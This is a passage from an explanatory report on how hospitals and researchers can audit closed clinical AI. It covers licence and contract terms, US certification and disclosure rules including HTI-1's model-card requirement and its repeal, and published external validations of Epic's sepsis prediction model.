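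Input features are harder to classify. Clinicians could see parameters by hovering over Epic's sepsis score, but Epic might still claim the full list as intellectual property. Under the Washington contract, customers must also follow Epic's online policy on such communications, which Epic can update, and use as little of Epic's confidential information as possible.

The rule applies only to certified products, so it does not cover any uncertified products that a certified vendor also sells. A hospital has a good argument that the rule covers a sepsis alert in a certified records system. It would not normally cover an image reader such as Transpara, a stand-alone note-writing assistant, or the language model that assistant uses. The rule would not stop the vendor of an uncertified product from forbidding customers to publish any test results.

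A developer that enforces a forbidden clause risks losing its certification, which would be a serious penalty because Medicare pays hospitals less if they do not use certified records systems. Developers have been barred from putting such clauses in new contracts since June 2020, and when they renew or amend an older contract, they must remove any it contains. Until then, they must tell affected customers every year that they will not enforce the clauses, as ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) explains. ModMed's *Communication Condition of Certification Notice* is one vendor's message to its customers about the rule. Developers may still sue over intellectual property, though, and a researcher who receives a lawyer's letter may cut the disputed passage rather than contest the claim.

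The communications rule appears to have survived the deregulation of October 2026 unchanged. The final rule cut 14 certification criteria and revised seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as much less sweeping than the original proposal. The contents of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), list changes to five of the conditions that developers must meet, and communications is not among them. The proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), did not list it either. Most of the changes take effect in late December 2026. However, because the communications rule applies only to certified software, users may lose some protection when they discuss a function that a vendor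 no longer needs to certify.

### The same audit on-premise and hosted

Suppose the licence allows the audit, and the team wants to run 2,000 past emergency visits with known outcomes through the current version of the model and then the next one. The table compares on-premise software, which runs on machines the hospital controls, with hosted software, which runs on servers belonging to the vendor or its supplier.

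| Step | On-premise | Hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Get a fixed version | Copy the installed version to a test server | Ask the vendor to keep one version available |
| Run old cases | Load them into the test copy | Submit them through the vendor's interface, if it accepts old cases |
| Keep patient data in place | Records stay on the hospital's machines | Records go to the vendor, perhaps with identifying details removed |
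| Log outputs | Record every input, output and version | Record what goes out and comes back; the vendor has the rest |
| Repeat after an update | Run the old and new copies side by side | Possible only if the vendor keeps the old version or the team saved its outputs |

A hospital does not always fully control its on-premise software. Under the Washington contract, the hospital provides the hardware, but its system may also use shared services that Epic or another company updates. The contract compares these to antivirus software that updates its own virus definitions. If a model ran on such a service, the hospital might not control the model's version, even if the records system ran on the hospital's own machines.

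The hospital cannot keep an old version in use indefinitely either. While it pays for maintenance, it must move to the current version within a transition period, currently 18 months from the new version's release. If it does not, Epic may raise its maintenance fees by 5% at the end of that period and every six months after that, or end maintenance on 90 days' notice. Eighteen months is enough for this audit but might be too short for a long trial.

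Testing software on old cases is difficult even with a local copy. A sepsis score calculated at 3 p.m. should use only what was in the chart at 3 p.m. If a nurse corrected a temperature that evening, or a blood culture came back the next day, the team must exclude that information, or the model may look better than it was. Image-reading software is easier to test this way because a mammogram does not change after it is taken. However, researchers in an English eye-screening trial found that some cloud products were hard to run offline.

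Hosted software also raises privacy questions, because in the United States a vendor that handles identifiable patient records for a hospital needs a privacy contract called a business associate agreement. An agreement written for routine care may not cover sending 2,000 old charts for a research project. Sample language from the Health Sector Coordinating Council forbids the vendor to use the hospital's data to validate its models without written consent. That's a sensible protection, but a hospital that wanted the vendor to run a test on those charts would have to consent first.

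Silent updates are a particular problem with hosted software. Suppose the model's sensitivity for patients under 34 falls from 50% in March to 40% in June. The mix of patients may have changed, staff may have started recording something differently, or the vendor may have replaced the model. If every score comes with a version number, the team can see whether the model changed. Without version numbers, the team can submit the same 200 charts every week. If the scores change while the hospital's settings stay the same, the vendor has probably changed something.

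This check is less reliable for a note-writing assistant, because a language model can produce different drafts from the same recording even when nobody has changed the model. The team would need to run each recording through the assistant several times before and after the suspected update, then compare how often the drafts contained errors.

### Locked copies and the DMCA

A hospital that has a copy of the software may still be unable to inspect the model. Vendors usually deliver compiled programs, whose machine instructions are hard for people to read. The weights may be in an encrypted file that the program unlocks only while running. The team could run as many charts as it liked through such a copy, but it would not have white-box access unless the vendor supplied the key or someone broke the encryption.

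Breaking the encryption could violate section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. This prohibition is separate from the licence and trade secret law, and can apply even if the hospital acquired its copy lawfully. The law is unsettled on whether copyright covers model weights, since training produces them automatically. But the same encryption may also protect the program's code, which copyright does cover.

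The law has permanent exceptions for encryption research, security testing and making programs work together, each with conditions. The Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions every three years. One granted in October 2024 covers good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, or on a system whose owner or operator has given permission. Another covers diagnosing, maintaining and repairing medical devices.

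If the team suspected that an attacker could tamper with the sepsis score, it might be able to rely on the security exemption. It would have a harder time using that exemption to investigate why the score misses sepsis in young adults, because poor accuracy in one age group is not a security flaw in the usual sense. The repair exemption also fits poorly, since the software may be working as the vendor designed it.

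In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI, but the Librarian refused. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms of use and control over their own platforms, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change. The same is true of much hosted clinical AI, where the hospital has no copy of the software to unlock. Even when an exemption applies, it does not cancel the licence, so the hospital could still breach a ban on reverse engineering.

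### Stacked suppliers

Some vendors cannot show an auditor the model weights because their product relies on another firm's closed model. A note-writing assistant, for example, may send the transcript and a set of instructions to the supplier's servers, where a language model drafts the note. The vendor can show an auditor its instructions, any checks it runs on the draft, and its speech recogniser if it built that itself. It normally has no copy of the language model's weights and knows little about the training data.

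The hospital's contract is with the vendor, so a right to audit the vendor does not automatically extend to the company that supplies the vendor's model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that hospitals get a list of every outside model and service in the product, be told when these relationships change, and have the right to reject particular subcontractors. It also recommends that vendors hold their suppliers to the hospital's security and privacy requirements. These terms would help the hospital find out whose model it is using, but a small vendor is unlikely to persuade a large AI company to let a hospital's auditor inspect its weights.

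Stacking also makes silent updates harder to detect. Language model companies often offer a dated version, which stays the same until they retire it, and a general name that always refers to the latest version. If the vendor uses the general name, the drafts can change when the vendor's own software has not, and the vendor might truthfully tell the hospital that it had not released an update.

The auditor can still test the complete product without access to anyone's model weights. Actors could record scripted consultations so that the audit team knows which symptoms and doses the draft should contain. If the vendor also provides the intermediate transcript, the team can narrow down the source of an error. If a dose is correct in the transcript but wrong in the draft, the error must have arisen after speech recognition, either in the language model or in the vendor's processing of its output.

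Licence terms can also divide responsibility between the hospital and its vendors. Under the Washington contract, Epic is not responsible for damage caused by products the hospital connects to its records system, such as data saved to the wrong patient's chart. The hospital must make sure the connection works as intended. If a separate note-writing assistant put a wrong dose in the record, the hospital would probably have to pursue the assistant's vendor, which might blame its supplier.

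Sometimes a hospital gets its software through another health system rather than directly from the vendor. Riverside County, California, gets the Epic platform for its public hospital as a service from Loma Linda University Shared Services. In 2024 the county was asked to approve an amendment that brought the contract's total to about $100 million. An auditor there might need cooperation from the county, Loma Linda and Epic.

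### Clauses a hospital could negotiate

A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample contract language is a useful starting point, but the council's cybersecurity group wrote it, and an auditor checking accuracy or fairness would need additional terms.

The first thing to ask for is a test copy of the software. The sample terms require the vendor to put every update in a test environment before it is used on patients. The hospital could add the right to load its own past cases, to let a named outside auditor use the copy, and to keep the old version available for perhaps 90 days after each update. For hosted software, a separate test account could serve the same purpose if the vendor kept the software version in that account fixed.

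The sample requires detailed release notes, including any changes to the AI model, at least 30 days before an update. The hospital may delay or reject an update that fails its tests, and the vendor must help it return to the previous version if performance gets worse. If the product is built on another company's language model, the contract should state that a new version of that model counts as an update. It should also require a version number on every output, because release notes do not show which model produced a particular patient's score.

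To audit the software, the hospital needs a log of the time, software version, inputs and result for each output. For a drafted note, it also needs the clinician's final text and, for a sample of consultations, the recording. Keeping every recording would make the audit easier but put more private conversations at risk. Under the sample contract, the hospital owns the inputs and outputs, and the vendor must return them within 30 days of the contract's end. The guide also recommends that the vendor then destroy any data it still holds, including logs. If only the vendor's logs show which version was running, the hospital should get that history before the vendor deletes it.

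A single sentence in the confidentiality clause could give the hospital ownership of results from tests on its own patients and the right to publish them, broken down by patient group. The vendor could have 30 days to point out mistakes but no power to stop publication, and it could still keep its code and weights confidential. The right to publish matters most for image readers and note-writing assistants, which the Cures Act rule usually does not cover.

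The sample audit clause lets the hospital, or a qualified outside auditor under a duty of confidentiality, inspect the vendor's systems, security and data handling on 30 days' notice. For the most critical products, the vendor must also provide an annual SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses its security controls. A vendor could pass all these checks with a model that misses twice as many cases in one group of patients as in another. To prevent this, the hospital should include accuracy and fairness in the audit's scope and guarantee the auditor at least query access.

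The sample performance guarantee has a similar weakness, because it promises a minimum accuracy measured by a method the parties choose. As with the invented groups A and B, overall accuracy can hide a large difference between groups in missed cases. A minimum sensitivity for each large patient group would be a better guarantee, provided the contract also limits false alarms. Otherwise the vendor could meet it by recommending a lower threshold.

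Few hospitals are likely to get all of this. Washington State negotiated for many public bodies, and its contract still bans reverse engineering and limits access. A small hospital might do better to focus on version numbers and the right to publish, since neither would require the vendor to reveal anything about how the model works.

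## Studies of what vendors disclose in writing

An outsider without a customer's help can still read what a vendor has written about its product. These documents include scientific papers, the summaries that regulators publish, and model cards, which describe a model's purpose, data, validation, performance and limits. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) and wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people. These documents are the most limited form of outside-the-box access because the vendor largely decides what they contain.

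Several research teams have scored vendors' documents by listing the items a good document should contain and calculating the share that each one includes. The score measures how much a vendor disclosed, so reporting a sensitivity of 40% earns the same point as reporting one of 80%.

### Epic's model documents

In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (2022), Lu, Callahan and colleagues at Stanford scored the documents for 12 of Epic's most commonly used models against 220 items. They drew the items from 15 published guidelines on how to report a model, merging similar requests. The typical document contained 39% of the items, and the best contained 47%.

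The length of the checklist makes 39% look worse than it is. Of its items, 77 each appear in only one guideline, and just 12 appear in ten or more. Epic's documents covered many of the common items, including the outcome definition, an AUC and the intended use, which were in all 12 documents.

The documents were weaker on the information an auditor would most want. Half or fewer reported external validation, uncertainty in the results or how the model handled missing data. They also often omitted results by sex, race or ethnicity. Epic updated its documentation after the researchers sent it their findings, so the scores apply to an older set of documents. Even a complete document would have needed checking, because hospital researchers had already found version 1 of the sepsis model less accurate than Epic reported.

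### Imaging products sold in Europe

AI software that reads medical images needs a CE mark before a company can sell it in the European Union. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body first examines the manufacturer's technical file, which stays confidential.

In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) examined how much of this information is public for 14 radiology products in class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's four risk classes. They searched vendors' websites, scientific papers and the European device database for answers to 55 questions about each product, giving one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one. The median score was 16 points out of 55 (29%), and scores ranged from 3.5 to 33.5.

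The team found little information about training data or about the patients and settings for which a product might be less suitable. Some of that information may be in the confidential files, but a hospital choosing between two products can't use it, and neither can a researcher trying to explain why one of them misses more fractures in older women.

In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence that 64 of 100 CE-marked AI products work. A follow-up with the same main title by Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) covered 173 products, using papers published up to March 2023, and found some peer-reviewed evidence for about two thirds of them. Between the two studies, the share of products with evidence on anything beyond accuracy, such as effects on doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs, rose from 18%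 to 31%.

Much of this research still came from the companies. Teams independent of the vendor wrote 45% of the papers, compared with 49% in the earlier review, a difference that chance could explain. The follow-up ends before the Swedish mammography trial reported any results, so it probably understates the evidence available today. But a paper may describe an older version of the product than the one on sale. The Duke researchers had the same doubt about the published accounts of QuantX and OsteoDetect.

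### Summaries published by the FDA

When the FDA lets a company market a medical device, it usually publishes a short summary of the evidence. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covers the summaries for 692 AI devices. Only 3.6% of these summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests.

Two analyses from 2025 were broader. Lin, Jain and colleagues, in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices cleared by the end of 2023. The summaries omitted the study design for 47% of them, the size of the training sample for 53% and demographic information for 96%. Mehta and colleagues, in *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, scored 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale and found an average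 of 3.3. Scores were only about 0.9 points higher after 2021, when the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts issued principles for good machine learning practice.

The three studies agree partly because they cover many of the same devices, so they shouldn't count as three independent confirmations. The FDA also sees more than it publishes, so if a summary gives no results for women over 70, an outsider cannot tell whether the company never tested the product on them or tested it and kept the results private.

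The FDA has never reviewed many of the risk scores built into health records, so they have no FDA summary. The main federal disclosure requirement for these scores came from the office that certifies records software.

### The American model-card rule

ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers of certified health software to describe their predictive tools to customers. Compliance was mandatory from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Special Report*. Certification is voluntary for developers, but 96% of hospitals had a certified records system in a 2021 survey cited by ASTP/ONC (2025).

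The rule defined predictive tools broadly. The definition, quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that the definition applied regardless of the tool's risk or intended use. It could therefore cover software that predicts missed appointments as well as software that predicts sepsis.

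The rule also limited this disclosure duty to tools that developers supplied as part of their certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. If a hospital bought an image reader or a note-writing assistant separately, the company that made it usually had no such duty.

For each tool it did cover, the rule listed 31 "source attributes" in nine groups. A developer could mark 11 of them as unavailable.

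| Subject | Attributes | Could be marked unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | 0 |
| Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | 4 | 0 |
| Uses to avoid, known risks and limits | 2 | 0 |
| Training data and certain inputs | 4 | 0 |
| Steps taken to make the output fair | 2 | 0 |
| External validation | 4 | 4 |
| Measured accuracy, fairness and effect on outcomes | 5 | 3 |
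| Monitoring after installation | 4 | 2 |
| Schedule for updates and corrections | 2 | 2 |

The 11 optional attributes included everything about external validation. A developer that had tested its model only on data from the same source as the training data could comply by stating that it had no external validation to report. This still helped a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, because it showed that the hospital would be among the first to test it on other patients.

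The rule required developers to disclose whether the model used certain sensitive inputs, such as race, language, sex or date of birth, and to describe how well the training data represented different groups. They did not have to disclose the model's weights, code or full feature list, which are the trade secrets they value most.

Developers had to describe the value the software produced, but the list had no separate entry for the label the model had learned to predict. Silcox and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicted healthcare costs. Its developer might have called the output a health risk score, and an auditor reading that description would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the label.

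HTI-1 also required developers to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools, including unfairness, unreliability and poor security, and to publish a summary of how they did this. But the source attributes went only to selected users at each customer, so an independent researcher needed a hospital's help to see them. The hospital might not have been free to share them, because the communications rule lets developers restrict disclosure of software documentation.

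### Why the requirement is ending

ONC is withdrawing these requirements through HTI-5, the deregulatory rule it published on 28 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The model-card requirement ends on 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers will have been subject to it for just under two years.

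Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will no longer have to provide the source attributes for predictive tools, manage the tools' risks as a condition of certification, or keep the information about either up to date. The original proposal, which ONC described as removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, went much further than the final rule, but both versions remove the model card requirement.

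ONC's reasons, as Nonalgorithmic summarises them, were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. At the proposal stage, ONC had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

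A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy software, oversee its use and investigate safety problems. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an unofficial handbook, offers some support for this, because its checklist for hospitals adopting clinical AI lists the source attributes as required. It also treats hospitals as bound by the rule when they build their own models, although the rule applied to developers of certified software.

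The commenters have the better argument about readership. If five members of a hospital's AI committee read a card once before approving a product for 2,000 clinicians, the usage log will show that almost nobody opened it, even though the committee may have relied on it to decide whether to buy the product. ONC's observation is a good reason not to display 31 attributes to a nurse during a shift, but ONC could have dropped the display and kept the duty to provide the information.

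The cost argument is harder to judge because ONC's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule and does not show how much developers spent on model cards. In the earlier proposal, ASTP/ONC estimated savings of $1.53 billion and expected no costs except the time people would spend reviewing it. But a hospital that still wants the information will have to negotiate for it, and hundreds of hospitals may ask the same vendor for the same document. Still, a small vendor might have found the paperwork a real obstacle, and ONC expects lower barriers to entry to give hospitals more products to choose from.

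The overlap with other regulators is partial. The FDA does not review many of these tools, and the nondiscrimination rule places its duty on healthcare providers, which may need the vendor's information to comply.

The vendors' own trade group was cautious in public. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed several of ONC's changes without mentioning model cards.

Developers may continue to provide cards voluntarily, and CHAI offers a template. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. Getting this information should be fairly easy for existing models, because the vendor has already prepared it. It will be harder for new models and versions, especially for a small hospital with little bargaining power.

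### Turning a document into a test

A model card is most useful to an auditor as a list of claims to check. For example, the card for a sepsis model might report an AUC of 0.85 among adults at three teaching hospitals. The developer might have used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and given no results by age.

An auditor at a community hospital would first need to know how the developer calculated the 0.85. At Tufts, the AUC of Epic's model depended heavily on whether the researchers used each patient's highest score or evaluated the predictions hour by hour. A card that reported only the higher figure would be accurate but could easily lead a hospital to expect too much from the alerts.

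The auditor would then repeat the calculation on local patients. If the result were only 0.75, the auditor could use the card to look for reasons it fell short, which would be hard to find from the score alone. The community hospital's patients might be older, or its staff might assign billing codes differently. The auditor could have doctors review a sample of charts to see how many sepsis cases the codes had missed.

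Because the card gives no results by age, the auditor would also know to calculate the sensitivity in each age group.

Written claims also make it easier to hold a vendor to account. The communications rule protects users of certified software who report that it did not work as the developer had represented, and users can make that case more easily when the developer has put a precise claim in writing. An auditor can test a claim such as "sensitivity of 60% in patients under 40", but not one as vague as "validated on a diverse population".

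A vendor's documents can't disclose failures the vendor never looked for, and they may be out of date. If the vendor changes the model in June and the model card still describes the March version, an auditor who compares local results with the card is checking one version against claims about another.

### How many hospitals run their own tests

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (2025). They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their records system. Among the hospitals with models, 61% reported that they had checked accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44% reported that they had checked for bias.

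The figures were higher a year later. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored it after installation. The two analyses may have differed in how they counted hospitals that tested only some of their models, so the real increase could be smaller than it looks.

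Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed models of their own. Small independent hospitals are less likely to have an analyst who can link scores to outcomes, so they have more reason to rely on the vendor's documents. The end of the model-card requirement may affect them most.

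The surveys show little about how good the tests were. Hospitals reported on themselves, and a hospital could truthfully say it had checked for bias after only comparing the AUC for men with the AUC for women. The Tufts results by age showed that such a comparison can miss a large gap in sensitivity. A hospital that found a gap had no duty to report its size to the surveyors, the vendor's other customers or the public.

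## Hospital studies that use stored scores and patient records

A hospital that already runs a closed model has most of what it needs to test it. The software saves each score with the time it appeared, and the hospital records what happened to the patient afterwards. Analysts link the two and count how often the score was right. The vendor doesn't have to reveal anything about the model, but the vendor's licence may restrict what the hospital publishes.

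To test a sepsis score, analysts collect every adult hospital stay from a chosen period. They decide which patients had sepsis and when it began, and discard any score recorded after that time, because a warning after onset is of little use. They then usually take the highest remaining score from each stay and count it as an alert if it reached the hospital's threshold. Most of the disagreement over Epic's sepsis model has been about how to define sepsis and which scores to count.

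### The 2021 study at Michigan

Karandeep Singh, who chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning in the University of Michigan's health system, became curious about vendors that disclosed little about their tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The health system had a licence for version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that they described the test as the first independent validation of the model, which 170 of Epic's customers were using.

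Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. Michigan treated a score of 6 or more as an alert. The study reported the numbers of total stays, sepsis cases, alerts and missed cases, from which the other counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
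| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and 6,128 of those stays did not involve sepsis, so its positive predictive value was 12%. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert in each stay. If they had re-evaluated patients at every alert to find sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case.

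An alert is most valuable when staff have not yet noticed the illness, so the researchers checked which patients had received timely antibiotics, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Of the 843 patients the model flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% received timely antibiotics, which leaves roughly 680 who were neither flagged by the model nor treated in time by staff.

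The model flagged 183 of the about 870 sepsis patients who went without timely antibiotics, or 21%. Reports of the study often said that it identified only 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, but that figure is too low because it divides the 183 by all 2,552 sepsis cases. The hospital would still have had to respond to alerts in 38 stays for each of those 183 patients.

### Epic's objections

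Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many possible cases. It said attending doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold, and that each hospital should tune the model before using it. Epic also said the model would probably have helped the 183 patients.

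Michigan's operations committee had chosen the threshold, and it was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, so it was less hypothetical than Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced the 6,128 false alerts, but the model would also have missed some of the 843 cases it caught. Changing the threshold would not have affected the AUC.

Epic also cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alert was introduced. Such comparisons can mislead because staff who are paying more attention to sepsis may diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if the alert saves nobody.

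### What counts as sepsis

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic developed version 1 on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and identified sepsis cases from billing codes. It set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which rely more on signs of inflammation and failing organs.

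In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh objected that hospitals and departments bill differently. He also objected that a model trained on billing data learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, although they sometimes miss it. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because he and Epic were measuring different things.

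Dutta and colleagues later measured how much the definition matters. They ran version 2 silently at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. They then evaluated the same scores, from 198,494 visits in 2024, against three standard definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training version 2 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
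| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

A vendor could correctly quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85. More than twice as many cases met Sepsis-3 as met SEP-1, so a hospital that counted missed cases would also get very different totals depending on which definition it used.

None of these definitions necessarily captures the moment when a warning would help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Most audits would count an alert two hours before the official onset as a success, but these clinicians would have started treatment five hours before that alert.

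### Scores from before treatment began

A sepsis score can look accurate because it reflects what the staff already suspect. Version 1 of the model used antibiotics as an input, so when a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them, the order could raise the score. If the patient met the formal criteria an hour later, an auditor would credit the model with an early warning, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis before the score rose.

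Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this at Michigan with 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They looked for the first sign that staff suspected sepsis: an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for infection) or a lactate test (which can show that organs are short of oxygen). In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The team then calculated the model's accuracy with three cut-offs.

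| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same model, hospital and alert threshold. The first row includes scores from patients who were already septic, which helps explain how some hospitals had reported strong results. In the last row, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

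Some of the drop in AUC has an explanation less damaging to the model. The chart contains less information early in a stay, and the typical sepsis patient had only 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the sepsis criteria were met. The analysis also uses each patient's highest score, and a patient treated in the second hour has few scores, while a patient who never becomes ill may have several days' worth. This difference could lower the AUC even for a sound model.

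To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built their own simple model, which used vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits but not clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the last two cut-offs, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Lack of early data therefore probably accounts for much of the decline, and reliance on clinicians' actions for some of the rest. The researchers suspected the antibiotics input in particular, but they were working from stored scores, so they could not remove it and rerun the model.

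### Different hospitals, different results

The model's accuracy also varied by hospital. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Version 1 performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases.

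Emergency departments present another difficulty because patients may arrive with sepsis already under way. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined version 1 of the model in two county emergency departments in Houston. In 2,253 of the 7,183 visits with alerts, the patient had sepsis at some point, giving a positive predictive value of 31% and a sensitivity of 41%. When the researchers counted an alert as correct only if sepsis fell within a six-hour window of it, the positive predictive value dropped to 7.6% and the sensitivity to 14.7%. The median warning time was zero minutes.

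Tuttle and colleagues note that AUCs in outside tests of version 1 have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The tests differed in their hospitals, patients, definitions and cut-offs, so the range doesn't show how much the model itself varied.

### Tests of the revised model

Version 2, released in 2022, is considerably better. Andrew Wong also led the largest test of it, which covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. All four had used version 1 for their alerts and kept it running in the background, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two versions on the same patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of version 2's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of version 1's.

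The new version also did much better on the test that version 1 had failed. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any of the four systems. Among the cases the new version caught, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the system.

Dutta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at Mass General Brigham, but with one less reassuring result. For Sepsis-3, the AUC held steady when they excluded scores generated after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores generated after the first lactate order. An AUC of 0.75 is still well above chance, but the drop suggests that version 2 may also look better once staff have begun to investigate.

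False alerts remain common. At the threshold that gave the best balance for Sepsis-3, the model detected 82% of cases at Mass General Brigham, but it issued alerts for one visit in five, and only 11% of those alerts were correct. The positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at high thresholds that few patients reached. Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

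The researchers also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour, before they had a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that period. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at one system and 30% at Michigan. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of early warning, because they had no usable score yet. But at Michigan, a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught only about 42% of all cases.

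This time, the AUCs at the four systems roughly matched or exceeded the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its internal tests. One reason may be that each system first retrained the model on its own patients, as Mass General Brigham did, so their results do not show how the general version performs. Tufts used the general version, and Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 there using each patient's highest score. However, the positive predictive value was 14.5% for whole stays and 4% for individual predictions.

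An editorial published with the 2021 study warned that more complex models might be impossible for hospitals to validate. Version 2 is much more complex than version 1, yet hospitals tested it the same way, because a stored-score audit needs only the model's outputs. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

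### An algorithm that predicted costs

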